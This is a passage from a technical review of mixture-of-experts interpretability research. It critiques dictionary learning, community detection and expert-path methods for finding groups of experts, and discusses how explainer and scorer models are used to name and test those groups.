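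The first term is the sum of squared errors. The second adds up all the strengths in $R$, which discourages using many atoms for one piece of text. The third adds up the greatest strength each atom reaches anywhere. An atom that already reaches 0.8 on one token can have a strength of up to 0.8 on any number of other tokens without increasing this term, but using a new atom always increases it. The third term therefore encourages reusing atoms and pushes unneeded ones to zero everywhere.

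In the example, a third atom with expert weights (0.6, 0.8, 1, 0.4) would reproduce token C by itself at strength 0.5. Adding it would lower the second term of the penalty, the sum of all strengths, from 2.1 to 1.9, but it would raise the sum of the maxima from 1.4 to 1.9. With both multipliers at 1, the total penalty would rise from 3.5 to 3.8, so the two original atoms are the better solution.

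Zhao and colleagues tested this on small patches of greyscale photographs, with 128 atoms available. The typical reconstruction error was 0.099 with both penalties, 0.112 without the maximum penalty and 0.117 with neither. The learned dictionary used fewer than a tenth of the available atoms. These results support using the penalties to describe images compactly, but a low reconstruction error cannot show whether the same penalties recover the groups that experts really form.

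### A second level of groups

Tang and colleagues extend the method by decomposing the dictionary itself. They approximate the first dictionary $D^1$ by a second one, so that

$$X \approx D^1R^1, \qquad D^1 \approx D^2R^2$$

Each coarse atom in $D^1$ becomes a weighted sum of finer atoms in $D^2$. In the example, the second atom had expert weights (0, 1, 0.5, 0.5). It is half of (0, 1, 1, 0) plus half of (0, 1, 0, 1), so it splits into two groups, one with experts 2 and 3 and the other with experts 2 and 4.

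The computer fits all levels by minimising three terms. With $X$ as $D^0$, the published formulas are

$$L_{\text{Rec}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\sum_{j=0}^{M} \left\|D^k_{:,j} - (D^{k+1}R^{k+1})_{:,j}\right\|_1 \cdot \frac{\|R^k_{:,j}\|_1}{N}$$

$$L_{\text{Dict}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\sum_{i=0}^{M} \|R^k_{i,:}\|_\infty, \qquad L_{\text{Sparse}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\sum_{j=0}^{M} \|R^{k+1}_{:,j}\|_1 \cdot \frac{\|R^k_{:,j}\|_1}{N}$$

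$$L_{\text{Total}} = L_{\text{Rec}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{Dict}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{Sparse}}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values and $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value. $L_{\text{Rec}}$ measures how badly each level reproduces the one above it, giving more weight to errors in atoms the text uses heavily. $L_{\text{Dict}}$ is the maximum penalty from Zhao and colleagues. $L_{\text{Sparse}}$ discourages building an atom from many finer ones, again with more weight on heavily used atoms. Tang and colleagues use two levels ($K = 2$) and set both multipliers to 1.

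Anyone reproducing the method has to correct these formulas first. With $K = 2$, the sums as printed include a term that needs a third dictionary, so the intended sums presumably stop at $k = 1$. The weights $R^0$ for the columns of $X$ are undefined, and 1 would be the natural choice. The formulas use column $j$ of $R^k$, but the usage of atom $j$ is in row $j$. The entries of $D$ also have no stated limit. Without one, multiplying $D$ by 100 and dividing $R$ by 100 shrinks the penalties without changing the product. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by keeping the entries of $D$ between 0 and 1, and Tang and colleagues may have done the same.

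Tang and colleagues set both multipliers to 1 to balance the three terms equally, but $L_{\text{Rec}}$ and $L_{\text{Sparse}}$ contain a division by $N$ and $L_{\text{Dict}}$ does not, so the balance depends on the size of the data. They note that Zhao and colleagues' procedure could compute the multipliers from the data instead. On images, that procedure gave 1.31 for the sparsity penalty and 1 for the maximum penalty.

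The names of the two penalties also changed between versions, and the published appendix does not match the published main text:

| Penalty | Preprint | Published main text | Published appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest strength of each atom | sparsity | dictionary size | inter-layer consistency |
| Total strength, weighted by usage | inter-layer consistency | sparsity | sparsity |

The formulas are essentially the same in both versions, so the problem is in the labelling. In the one test that varied the penalties, leaving out either one lowered the average accuracy of a pruned DeepSeek-MoE-16B by less than one percentage point.

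#### How many groups there are

Tang and colleagues do not state the number of atoms directly, but their figures for DeepSeek-MoE-16B imply 800 at the first level and 1,728 at the second, as many as the model has routed experts. Their resource estimate includes matrices of 1,728 × 1,728 and 1,728 × 800 numbers, and one of their examples includes a second-level atom numbered 1156, so the second level must be the larger one.

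The 1,728 fine atoms are enough for the second level to give every expert its own atom, which would reproduce the first level perfectly without forming any groups. Only the penalties discourage this solution. We would need to know how many atoms remained in use and how many experts a typical atom contains to judge how well the penalties work, but Tang and colleagues report neither.

#### What the hierarchy adds

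One example shows DeepSeek-MoE-16B processing a question about the radioactive decay of thorium-234. At the first level, atom 27 covers the running text and atom 446 covers the mathematical parts. At the second level, atom 446 splits into atom 94, which covers numbers, and atom 1156, which covers symbols. Atom 27 leads only to atom 659, which covers practically the same words, so the second level adds almost nothing there.

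Tang and colleagues present this as a semantic hierarchy that the model has learned, but some nesting would appear whatever the model had learned. If no weight is negative, a coarse atom that is a sum of finer atoms must contain all of their experts, even if the matrix is made of random numbers. For example, the atom for experts 2, 3 and 4 contains the pairs it splits into.

The separation of numbers from symbols would be better evidence, but it is hard to derive from the formulas. $R^2$ has a column for each coarse atom, not for each token, so a token's use of the fine atoms has to come from the product $R^2R^1$. If a digit and an equals sign both use only atom 446, the product gives them atoms 94 and 1156 in identical proportions and so cannot separate them. Either the digits and symbols also differ in their use of other coarse atoms, or the team fitted the fine atoms to the tokens in a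 separate step that the paper does not describe.

### Passages or tokens

It is also unclear what a column of $X$ stands for. Tang and colleagues define each entry as a sum over a whole passage. If $\alpha^{(i)}_{t,j,k}$ is the routing weight that token $t$ of passage $i$ gives to expert $k$ in layer $j$, and the passage has $T$ tokens, then

$$v_{i,j,k} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha^{(i)}_{t,j,k}$$

They use 2,812 samples in mathematics, computer science, physics, law and psychology from MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult exam questions. By this definition $X$ would have 2,812 columns, but they report in the appendix that they trained the dictionary on 604,109 tokens from MMLU-Pro. If those tokens come from the same samples, the average is 215 tokens per sample.

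Other details suggest one column per token. In the thorium example, Tang and colleagues assign single words and digits to atoms, which requires a strength for each token. They also state that activation weights lie between 0 and 1, which is true of a token's routing weights but not of a sum over 215 tokens. But in both versions of the paper, they explicitly describe the sum as the input to the rest of the analysis.

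Dictionary learning on sums over a passage has the weakness described earlier for pairs, so it would put the experts for Latin species names and for citation numbers in one atom. Only atoms learned from single tokens can support the claim that experts work on the same input together.

Passage sums also grow with the length of the passage, so long questions would influence the atoms more than short ones. And they would provide only 2,812 columns for the 800 atoms in the first level, or three to four per atom, so many atoms could end up describing individual questions. Using each of the 604,109 tokens as a column would give about 755 columns per atom.

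### Agreement with the most frequent pairs and triples

Tang and colleagues checked their atoms against an exhaustive count of combinations of two or three experts, ranked by frequency. Sixty percent of the atoms were among the 10% most frequent combinations. They stopped at three experts because larger groups would have taken too much computation.

If the atoms were combinations drawn at random, only 10% of them would be in the top 10%, so the method does pick out frequent combinations. A method that minimises reconstruction error should find them, because a combination that occurs in many columns of $X$ accounts for much of the error if no atom represents it. But this wasn't guaranteed, since the optimisation never counts combinations.

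The top 10% is also a large category, so a combination can be in it without being remarkable. In their preprint, Tang and colleagues name Phi-3.5-MoE as the model for this analysis. Its 512 routed experts form 130,816 pairs and 22 million triples, so the top 10% includes about 13,000 pairs and 2.2 million triples. For DeepSeek-MoE-16B, it would include about 149,000 pairs and 86 million triples.

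Uneven usage alone could produce the same result. Suppose all experts fire independently, but the busiest 32% fire far more often than the rest. Pairs of these busy experts make up about 10% of all pairs (0.32 × 0.32) and rank highest, so an atom made of any two of them would pass the check. Ranking combinations by lift, or against a shuffled baseline, would remove the advantage that busy experts get from firing often.

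Tang and colleagues describe the remaining 40% as less common combinations that help the model with a wider range of tasks. That may be true of some, but an atom outside the top 10% could also be an artifact of fitting the dictionary, and the comparison can't distinguish between the two. Frequency also isn't a guide to meaning, since two experts that run together on every comma would rank far above two that run together only on terms of maritime law.

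A more basic limitation is that the check covers only groups small enough to count, while dictionary learning is meant to find larger ones. Even for the small groups, the check needs a cut-off to decide which experts an atom contains, because an atom gives every expert a weight and many of the weights may be small. Tang and colleagues do not give the cut-off they used.

### Other ways to find groups

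Tang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not tune dictionary learning extensively or compare it extensively with other pattern-finding methods. They chose it because it had worked well elsewhere, and they were more interested in the experts than in the algorithm. Several alternatives use the same routing data but define a group differently.

#### Non-negative matrix factorisation

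Non-negative matrix factorisation also solves $X \approx DR$, and requires only that no entry of $D$ or $R$ be negative. Atoms can then add but never cancel, which suits routing weights because they are never negative. Zhao and colleagues' method is already close to this, because their model keeps the entries of both $D$ and $R$ between 0 and 1.

It would be easy to compare this method with plain non-negative factorisation by setting both penalties to zero, refitting the same matrix, and checking whether the same groups appear. If they do, the groups do not depend on the particular penalties. Published applications of plain non-negative factorisation to expert routing are hard to find, so there are no results to compare with those of Tang and colleagues.

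#### Topic models

Topic models, which were developed to study document collections, treat a document as a mixture of topics and a topic as a list of word probabilities. A legal topic might give high probabilities to "court" and "plaintiff". When topic models are applied to routing, passages replace documents and experts replace words, so a topic is a set of experts that the router is likely to select often for a certain kind of passage.

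This approach suits passage totals, and like dictionary learning it lets an expert belong to several groups. It also shares the weakness of passage totals. Treating each token as a short document of 162 experts would avoid that weakness, but standard topic models assume that the words of a document are independent once the topics are known. Routing breaks this assumption because each layer selects exactly six different experts. The effect of this limit could then appear in the results as a difference in topic.

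#### Frequent-itemset mining

Frequent-itemset mining, which retailers use to find products that customers buy together, here treats each token as a basket of 162 experts. It finds every group of experts that occurs in more than a chosen share of tokens. It doesn't have to count every combination, because a group cannot be more frequent than any smaller group inside it. Once a pair falls below the threshold, the search can skip all larger groups that contain it.

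Each result is a list of experts with an exact count, so there is no membership cut-off to choose, as there is with an atom. Because the method can skip so many groups, it could extend the exhaustive check beyond three experts, at least for common groups. However, large baskets can produce too many results. If ten experts often fire together, all 1,023 groups they can form pass the threshold, and each further expert roughly doubles that number. Some versions therefore report a group only if adding any other expert would make it less frequent. The threshold also favours experts that fire often, for the same reason that ranking by frequency does.

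#### Community detection

Community detection starts from a graph in which each expert is a node and the weight of a link reflects how often two experts fire together. The usual aim is to divide the nodes so as to maximise modularity:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(w_{ij} - \frac{d_i d_j}{2m}\right)\delta_{ij}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between experts $i$ and $j$, $d_i$ is the total weight of $i$'s links, and $2m$ is the sum of these totals over all experts. $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if the two experts are in the same community and 0 otherwise. The fraction inside the brackets is the link weight expected from the two experts' total link weights, so a community scores well only if its members are linked more strongly than expected. The Louvain algorithm starts with every expert in its own community. It moves experts one at a time into neighbouring communities as long as $Q$ rises,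 then merges each community into a single node and repeats.

Correcting for general activity is an advantage over dictionary learning on raw routing weights, which can easily put two busy but unrelated experts in the same atom. However, the graph discards information that dictionary learning uses. Suppose experts 1 and 2 fire together on verbs, 2 and 3 on dates, and 1 and 3 on brackets. All three pairs have strong links, so the experts look like a community, but no token selects all three. A list of frequent triples would omit them, and dictionary learning could represent them correctly as three separate pairs. Louvain also puts each expert in exactly one community, so it must assign a polysemantic expert to just one of its roles.

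*Router Prior Bias* finds communities of experts by applying Louvain to each layer separately, using only the strongest 10% of links. The communities are clear enough to track through further training in Moonlight-16B-A3B, but they are weak in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has the same numbers of experts, because its routers spread tokens almost evenly over them. A group-finding method would still return groups for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but those groups may reflect little structure in the model.

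Chakrabarti and colleagues looked for communities of experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, linking experts by their normalised pointwise mutual information on 13 datasets. They found more communities in later layers than in early ones and describe them as stable across datasets, but give no measure of the agreement. They also counted cliques, which are sets of experts in which every pair has a strong link, and found that their number and size varied with depth. Cliques are stricter than communities but still depend on pairs, so the three experts for verbs, dates and brackets would qualify as a clique.

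Both studies build a separate graph for each layer. A single graph of all 1,728 experts in DeepSeek-MoE-16B would allow communities to span layers, as Tang and colleagues' atoms do. As with lift, links within a layer would need a different baseline from links between layers.

#### Groups that do not come from co-activation

Louvain can find very different groups in the same model if the links between experts measure something else. *Occult* (2025) uses raw counts of joint selections, aiming to reduce communication between processors. *ACE* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the outputs of adapters, small trainable additions to each expert that adapt a model to a new task. After a short period of training, it feeds the same 10,000 tokens to every adapter in a layer, whether or not the router would have selected that expert, and links the experts whose adapters produce similar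 outputs.

Lee and colleagues then give each community one larger shared adapter. In OLMoE, this raised average accuracy on eight commonsense tests from 74.1% to 75.6% with the same number of trainable parameters, so the groups have some practical value. But the groups contain experts that need similar adjustments, and two such experts might never fire together.

Chakrabarti and colleagues compared how strongly pairs of experts co-activate with how similar their parameters are. The correlation was between 0.09 and 0.21 for the part of an expert that controls which of its neurons respond, and close to zero for the parts that compute the output. Experts that fire together therefore mostly have different parameters, and grouping experts by parameter similarity would not reveal the groups in the routing.

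One can also group tokens instead of experts. *EMO* (2026) clusters the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents by their routing probabilities, which amounts to grouping the columns of $X$ instead of factorising it. The clusters show which tokens the model routes alike. But each token belongs to only one cluster, whereas in dictionary learning a token can combine several groups, as token C did.

### Stability and controls

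Zhao and colleagues' dictionary learning algorithm starts with random values for $D$ and $R$, then improves them in turn until the fit stops getting better. Different starting values can produce different atoms that fit equally well. If expert group 446 appeared in only one run out of ten, it would reflect the starting values more than the model. Tang and colleagues do not report any test with several random starts.

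Such a test would take little compute by the standards of the field, even with ten runs. The paper's appendix gives the training time as about 20 minutes on four graphics processors, while the main text gives it as about two minutes on a single older one. Each atom in one run could be matched to the most similar atom in another, and the share with a close match would measure stability. Repeating the fit on separate halves of the questions would also show whether the groups depend on the particular text.

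They report no shuffled control either. Dictionary learning returns atoms for any matrix, even one in which the experts are unrelated. The swaps described earlier could produce such a matrix from the model's own selections. If the atoms fitted the real selections no better than the shuffled ones, they would reflect only how often each expert is selected.

*Router Prior Bias* reports both kinds of test for its communities in Moonlight-16B-A3B after further training. For the control, the NAVER team generated 100 random graphs per case, with the expected link between two experts depending only on how often each is used. The real graphs had higher modularity in every case, by 0.13 to 0.21 on average, so usage alone does not explain the communities.

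To test stability, the team compared divisions of the experts by their normalised mutual information, which is 1 for identical divisions and 0 for unrelated ones. They used this score mainly to compare communities before and after training. Replacing the Louvain algorithm with Leiden, a refinement of it, changed the scores by at most 0.009. Using different random seeds changed them by 0.03 on average and at most 0.05. The threshold for including links mattered far more. In one trained model, agreement with the original communities was 0.75 with the strongest 5% of links, 0.63 with 10% and 0.49 with 20%.

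Even a fairly high score can mislead. The team trained a model while forcing its tokens onto experts shuffled across communities, which should have disrupted the original groups. Of the four models compared, this one had the highest agreement with the original communities, at 0.64 to 0.65, although its accuracy collapsed. The team attributes this to the measure's limited resolution on weakly clustered graphs. For the same reason, a stability test for atoms would need its own baseline, which would be the agreement between dictionaries learned from shuffled data.

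## Following one token's path through the experts

An expert path is an expert group with exactly one member per layer, listed in layer order. For a token passing through layers 8 to 16, the path is the sequence $(e_8, e_9, \dots, e_{16})$, where $e_l$ is the expert with the highest router score in layer $l$. Two tokens belong to the same group if all nine entries match. Grouping tokens this way requires no fitting, so the groups don't depend on random starts or penalty settings, which can change dictionary atoms.

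Matching exact paths is rigid, though. A token can combine several dictionary atoms but has only one path, and a mismatch in a single layer puts it in a different group. If two tokens with the same meaning had a 90% chance of being routed the same way in each layer, independently of the other layers, they would share a nine-layer path only 39% of the time.

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that paths are nevertheless the natural unit for interpreting these models. They hold that single experts are polysemantic but paths are monosemantic. Their explanation starts from how the router computes its scores.

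### The part of the hidden state that affects the scores

A router multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a matrix $R$ that has one row per expert. If a change to $h$ is at right angles to every row, no score changes. Ye and colleagues find the directions that do matter with singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix:

$$R = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad h^{\text{vis}} = VV^\top h, \qquad h^{\text{inv}} = h - h^{\text{vis}}$$

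The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, and every row of $R$ is a combination of them. Multiplying $h$ by $VV^\top$ keeps the part of $h$ that lies along these directions, which is the part visible to the router. The rest is invisible to it. Since the rows of $R$ lie entirely along the columns of $V$, $RVV^\top = R$, and therefore

$$R\,h^{\text{inv}} = Rh - RVV^\top h = 0$$

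The invisible part adds exactly zero to every expert's score, so it cannot affect selection in that layer.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, $h = (3, 1)$, and the router has two experts with the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1). $V$ has a single column, (1, 1) divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The visible part of $h$ is (2, 2) and the invisible part is (1, −1). Expert 1's score is 3 + 1 = 4. The visible part contributes 2 + 2 = 4 and the invisible part contributes 1 − 1 = 0. Expert 2's score is −4. A different hidden state, (12, −8), has the same visible part and gets the same two scores.

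In real models, only a small part of the hidden state is visible to a router. gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts per layer and hidden states of 2,880 numbers, so at most 32 of 2,880 dimensions (1.1%) are visible. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the limit is 128 of 2,048 (6.3%). The invisible part still affects the model's output, because the selected experts process the whole hidden state and later layers receive it too.

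Even the visible part includes one direction that doesn't affect selection, because a change along it raises all scores equally and leaves their ranking the same. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, remove this direction by subtracting the average router vector from every row. In all four models they studied, the routers still selected exactly the same experts.

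Ye and colleagues do not mention normalisation, which complicates their account. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs* that the models rescale the hidden state to a standard size before the router multiplies it. The guarantee is exact for the rescaled vector. If the hidden state is split before rescaling, a larger invisible part shrinks all the scores by the same factor. This makes the routing weights more even, but it can change the ranking only if the router also adds a fixed bias to each score.

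### What each part predicts

Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the top-ranked expert from one part of the hidden state. They used about 2 million tokens of web text and six models: Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b, OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, GLM-4.5-Air and Granite-4-Tiny.

| Input to the probe | Accuracy for the same layer's expert | Accuracy for the next layer's expert |
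|---|---|---|
| Visible part | about 99% | about 35% |
| Invisible part | about 67% | about 65–75% |

The probe's 99% accuracy on the visible part is close to guaranteed, because that part determines the router's scores and a linear probe can copy the router's matrix. This result confirms that the calculation is right. The 67% accuracy on the invisible part shows that a probe's accuracy does not measure influence. The invisible part has no effect on the choice of experts in its own layer, but it still predicts that choice, presumably because both parts describe the same token in the same context.

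Ye and colleagues conclude from the next-layer figures that the visible part has almost no information about the next layer's choice of experts, and that each layer's experts turn invisible content into the next layer's visible part. The first conclusion is too strong, because predictions from the visible part are right 35% of the time, while a random guess among 32 to 128 experts would be right 1–3% of the time. The invisible part also has 15 to 89 times as many dimensions as the visible part, so it would predict almost anything better. Training a probe on an equally small random slice of the invisible part would show how much of the gap in accuracy comes from size alone.

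Li and colleagues give more direct evidence of where the next layer's scores come from. Because each layer adds its output to the hidden state, they can split each router score into contributions from the token's initial vector and from the earlier layers. They measure a source's influence by how much its contributions vary between experts, since adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the routing. In OLMoE, the initial vector's influence falls quickly with depth. After the first few layers, the outputs of earlier experts usually have more influence than attention outputs.

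This supports the idea that experts influence later routing decisions, and the influence can extend beyond the next layer. The outputs of OLMoE's second and fifth layers continue to affect routing much deeper in the model, and Li and colleagues trace most of this effect to two experts.

### Whether each layer sorts tokens differently

Ye and colleagues argue that a single routing choice is coarse. They trained probes on only the 2% of hidden-state dimensions with the largest average values. The probes predicted the top-ranked expert with roughly 30–80% accuracy, compared with 1–6% for a random 2% of dimensions, so a few dimensions account for much of each choice. They also found that the part of the hidden state visible to the router changes substantially from one layer to the next, while the invisible part stays similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.75–0.90 in most layers.

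They infer that each layer sorts tokens by a different property. If one layer separated foods from places, the next separated nouns from verbs, and a third separated singular from plural, a path through all three would pick out a narrow group of tokens even though each choice is broad. The combinations of ambiguous experts described earlier work the same way. If the second layer repeated the first layer's sorting, its choice would add no information about the token.

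The change in the visible part is weak evidence for this, because untrained routers would produce it too. Two random sets of 32 directions in a space of 2,880 dimensions hardly overlap, so even if the hidden state did not change between two layers of gpt-oss-20b, its visible parts under two untrained routers would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.01. Two routers can also use different directions and still sort tokens similarly, if the hidden state encodes the same distinction in both sets.

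Labzin and colleagues tested for this kind of hidden similarity. They rotated each layer's visible coordinates to bring the same token as close as possible to the same position in every layer. A rotation preserves the distances between tokens, so it removes differences in direction but not differences in how a layer arranges the tokens. They then fitted a single linear rule for all layers to predict each token's position in the next layer.

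The shared rule explained 39–71% of the variance in the four models, which is 79–90% of what separate rules for each layer explained. Without the rotation, it explained 3–22%. Assuming that tokens stay where they are explained 14–61%. Much of the apparent change between layers is therefore a change of coordinates. But the layers are not interchangeable, since averaging or sharing their router weights badly damaged the models.

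In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) found strong links between a token's expert choices in adjacent layers. They trained a model with 24 layers, 16 experts per layer and a separate router in each layer. They then paired each expert with one in the next layer to maximise how often the pairs fired together. A token's top-ranked expert was followed by its partner 62% of the time, compared with about 6% if the choices were independent and the experts were used evenly. If gpt-oss-20b behaves similarly, a nine-layer path contains far less information than nine independent choices would. Successive layers add distinctions but also repeat much of the earlier sorting.

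### Tokens that share a path

To show the effect of context, Ye and colleagues plotted 500 paths of the colon token through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The colons marked a type in code, as in "a: int", introduced a list, or separated hours from minutes. The paths formed visibly different bundles for these three uses, even though the token was the same.

The plot shows that context affects the path, but it does not isolate the colon's role. The type annotations come from code and most of the introductory colons from ordinary prose, so the difference could reflect the kind of text. Comparing type annotations with colons in Python dictionaries would be a stricter test. Ye and colleagues also report no measure of how well the path predicts the role. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) has a similar example from a purpose-built model. It compares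 "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank", and finds that the selected experts overlap by only 14% in the first two steps of the path and 33% in the third.

For the main experiment, Ye and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish web text through gpt-oss-20b and grouped tokens that took identical paths through layers 8 to 16. They chose these middle layers because the visible part contains the least information about a token's language, identity and position there. Hayashi and colleagues likewise found that token identity dominates routing in the first layers but not in the middle ones. Other work, such as *Semantic Parallelism* (2025), suggests that tokens are strongly tied to particular experts regardless of context.

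One path contains the English word "overseas" and the Chinese words 海外 and 境外, which have similar meanings. The three have no spelling in common, so word form can't explain why they share a path. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) supports the general pattern by showing that, in gpt-oss-20b and three other models, translations of the same text use many of the same experts in the middle layers.

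Another path contains "cholesterol", "sugar", the Chinese word for blood lipids and the Spanish word for fat. Ye and colleagues label it nutritional substances. This could count as one concept or several related ones, because they don't limit how broad a concept can be. They describe the published examples as representative of thousands of equally coherent groups.

A shared path also does not show that the experts on it compute anything specific to the concept. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) points out that the difference between two tokens' router scores is at most the distance between their hidden states times a constant that depends on the router. Tokens with nearly identical hidden states therefore get nearly identical scores. If the model already represents "overseas" and 海外 alike by layer 8, the two tokens will tend to follow the same path whatever the experts compute.

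### How many tokens have company

With 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are $32^9$, or about $3.5 \times 10^{13}$, possible paths. If routers chose experts uniformly at random, we would expect only one or two pairs among the 10 million tokens in the experiment to share a path. Thousands of groups are far more than chance would produce, but they could still cover a small part of the text. For example, 5,000 groups of 20 tokens would contain 1% of it. Ye and colleagues do not report how many tokens share a path with another token.

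In the best available count, Gu and colleagues found that 7.18 million tokens followed 6,263,708 different paths through their 24-layer model, an average of 1.15 tokens per path. At least 74% of the tokens therefore followed a path that no other token followed. The share is probably lower in the gpt-oss-20b experiment, because paths through nine layers would coincide more often than paths through 24, but nobody has published that figure.

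Gu and colleagues found that some paths are common and contain recognisable kinds of token. Some mostly contain punctuation, while others mostly contain people's names, expressions of time, or verbs such as "said" and "explained". They also describe their tokens as clustering into a small fraction of the possible paths, but this is less informative, since 7 million tokens can't occupy more than a tiny fraction of $10^{29}$ paths.

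A path that only one token follows is trivially monosemantic, because any sufficiently fine division of the text produces groups with a single meaning. The claim that paths are monosemantic is therefore informative only for paths that many tokens follow, and a fair test would compare those paths with same-sized groups of tokens formed in some other way.

The same function can also involve many different paths. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) examines which experts run while a Qwen model produces the marker that ends its answer. The marker always has the same function, but the routes differed so consistently between ten mathematics problems that fewer than 5% of similar routes came from different problems. The preceding token may explain some of this difference, because the experts were processing that token when the model predicted the marker.

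*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) compares paths by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one path into another. Two paths that differ in one layer therefore count as close, whereas an all-or-nothing comparison would count them only as different. Substitutions work best here, because an insertion shifts expert numbers into other layers, where they refer to different experts.

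Following only the top-ranked expert also leaves out most of the computation. gpt-oss-20b selects four experts per layer, or 36 over nine layers, and the path includes only nine of them. Two tokens on the same path could differ in all 27 others. The path can also change while the same four experts run, because a tiny change in scores can swap the top two experts when they are nearly tied. Requiring all four experts to match in every layer would be far too strict, because there are about $10^{41}$ possible combinations.

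The top-ranked expert may be enough for some purposes. *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (2024) describes classifiers that predict a token's part of speech from its path alone. For five of the six models, accuracy was between 79% and 88%, whether the classifier received the full routing information or only the top-ranked experts. Guessing each word's most common part of speech was more accurate, at 91%, but it requires knowing the word.

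Gu and colleagues also tested how many paths a model needs. They took a variant in which neighbouring layers share a router, paused training after 1.25% of the run and recorded the most frequent paths, then resumed training with tokens restricted to those paths. Average accuracy on eight tests was 46.2% with 10 paths, 48.2% with 100 and 48.9% with 500, compared with 48.7% without a restriction. At least in this small model, the millions of rare paths brought no measurable benefit on the tests.

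### Comparing clusters from the two parts

Ye and colleagues attribute the coherent groups to the visible part of the hidden state. To test this, they also needed to group tokens by the invisible part, which does not affect which experts are selected and so gives no path to group by. They therefore used k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters of nearby points. At each layer they formed 32 clusters, to match the number of experts, and then grouped tokens that shared a cluster at every layer from 8 to 16. They did this separately for the visible part, the invisible part and the whole hidden state.

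They sampled 100 groups of each kind, discarded the roughly 5% that an automated scorer rated uninterpretable, and counted the distinct tokens among ten samples from each remaining group.

| Basis of the groups | Rated interpretable | Distinct tokens per ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Visible part | at least 95% | 4.3 |
| Invisible part | at least 95% | 1.1 |
| Whole hidden state | at least 95% | 1.4 |

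Groups based on the invisible part nearly always consist of one repeated token. Those based on the visible part include several different tokens and are still interpretable, which supports the view that routing depends less on word form than the rest of the hidden state does. However, these groups average only 4.3 distinct tokens in ten samples, so more than half the samples repeat a token already in the group. Some of the distinct tokens may also be spelling variants, since tokenizers usually treat "Exhibition" and "exhibition" as different tokens.

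By Ye and colleagues' own scoring, all three kinds of group are about equally interpretable and differ in the variety of their tokens. The results therefore do not show what the abstract claims, that the visible part produces more monosemantic groups. The numbers are also for k-means clusters, which only approximate expert paths, since a cluster boundary may not fall where the router switches from one expert to another.

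The difference in variety may also come partly from size. The visible part has at most 32 dimensions and the invisible part has at least 2,848, so the invisible part has far more room for details that identify a single token. Repeating the clustering with 32 random dimensions, or with the 32 that vary most between tokens, would show whether the router's own directions are special.

The interpretability scores are hard to judge because nearly every group passed. Ye and colleagues do not describe the scorer or report how it rates groups of randomly chosen tokens. They also did not score single experts the same way, so the experiment does not directly compare experts with paths. Lasy and colleagues provide separate evidence that experts in gpt-oss-20b are polysemantic. They took the 20 features that best predict each expert's selection in layer 20 and sorted them by meaning into about 50 topics.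 An expert's features covered 11.3 topics on average, compared with about 16.6 for random features. But Herbst and colleagues found that short descriptions predict most single experts' activity well in other models, so the contrast between ambiguous experts and clear paths may depend on the test used.

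## Naming experts and groups, and testing the names

A label such as "nutritional substances" for an expert path is a hypothesis about which tokens take that path, and researchers can test it by checking whether it predicts the routing of new text. Because there are hundreds or thousands of units (experts, atoms or paths) to name, they use language models for both naming and testing. They collect the tokens on which a unit fires, and one model, the explainer, describes what these tokens have in common. A second model, the scorer, uses the description to predict whether the unit fires in new examples.

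### What a fair test needs

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) lists three tasks a scorer can be given: predicting how strongly the unit fires on every token (simulation), deciding whether it fires anywhere in a passage (detection), and judging individual tokens within a passage (fuzzing). The paper attributes most of the variation in scores to choices in the pipeline, so a score is hard to interpret without the details of the test.

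Studies of experts usually report F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the scorer's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of firing examples that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A scorer that always answers "yes" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of positive examples. Its F1 is 0.67 if half the examples are positive and 0.26 if 15% are. An F1 of 0.6 is therefore a poor result in the first case and a fairly good one in the second.

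The choice of negative examples matters just as much. Suppose an expert fires on colons in type annotations, as in "a: int", but not in clock times, and the explainer names it "colons". Random negatives rarely have a colon as the marked token, so this name would get a nearly perfect score. Hard negatives, such as colons on which the expert doesn't fire, would show that the name is too broad. Ye and colleagues' finding that colons take different paths in different roles suggests that such cases are common. The word "bank" is another example, since *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* found mostly different experts for its river and finance senses.

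*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses both kinds of negatives in a related setting. For each unit, it takes 50 random examples in which the unit is silent and up to 50 in which a similar unit fires instead. Two language models write descriptions, and each tests only the other's.

A test also needs a baseline built from token statistics. The simplest baseline lists the tokens on which an expert fires most often and predicts that the expert fires whenever one of them appears. A description that predicts no better than this baseline has not captured anything about context.

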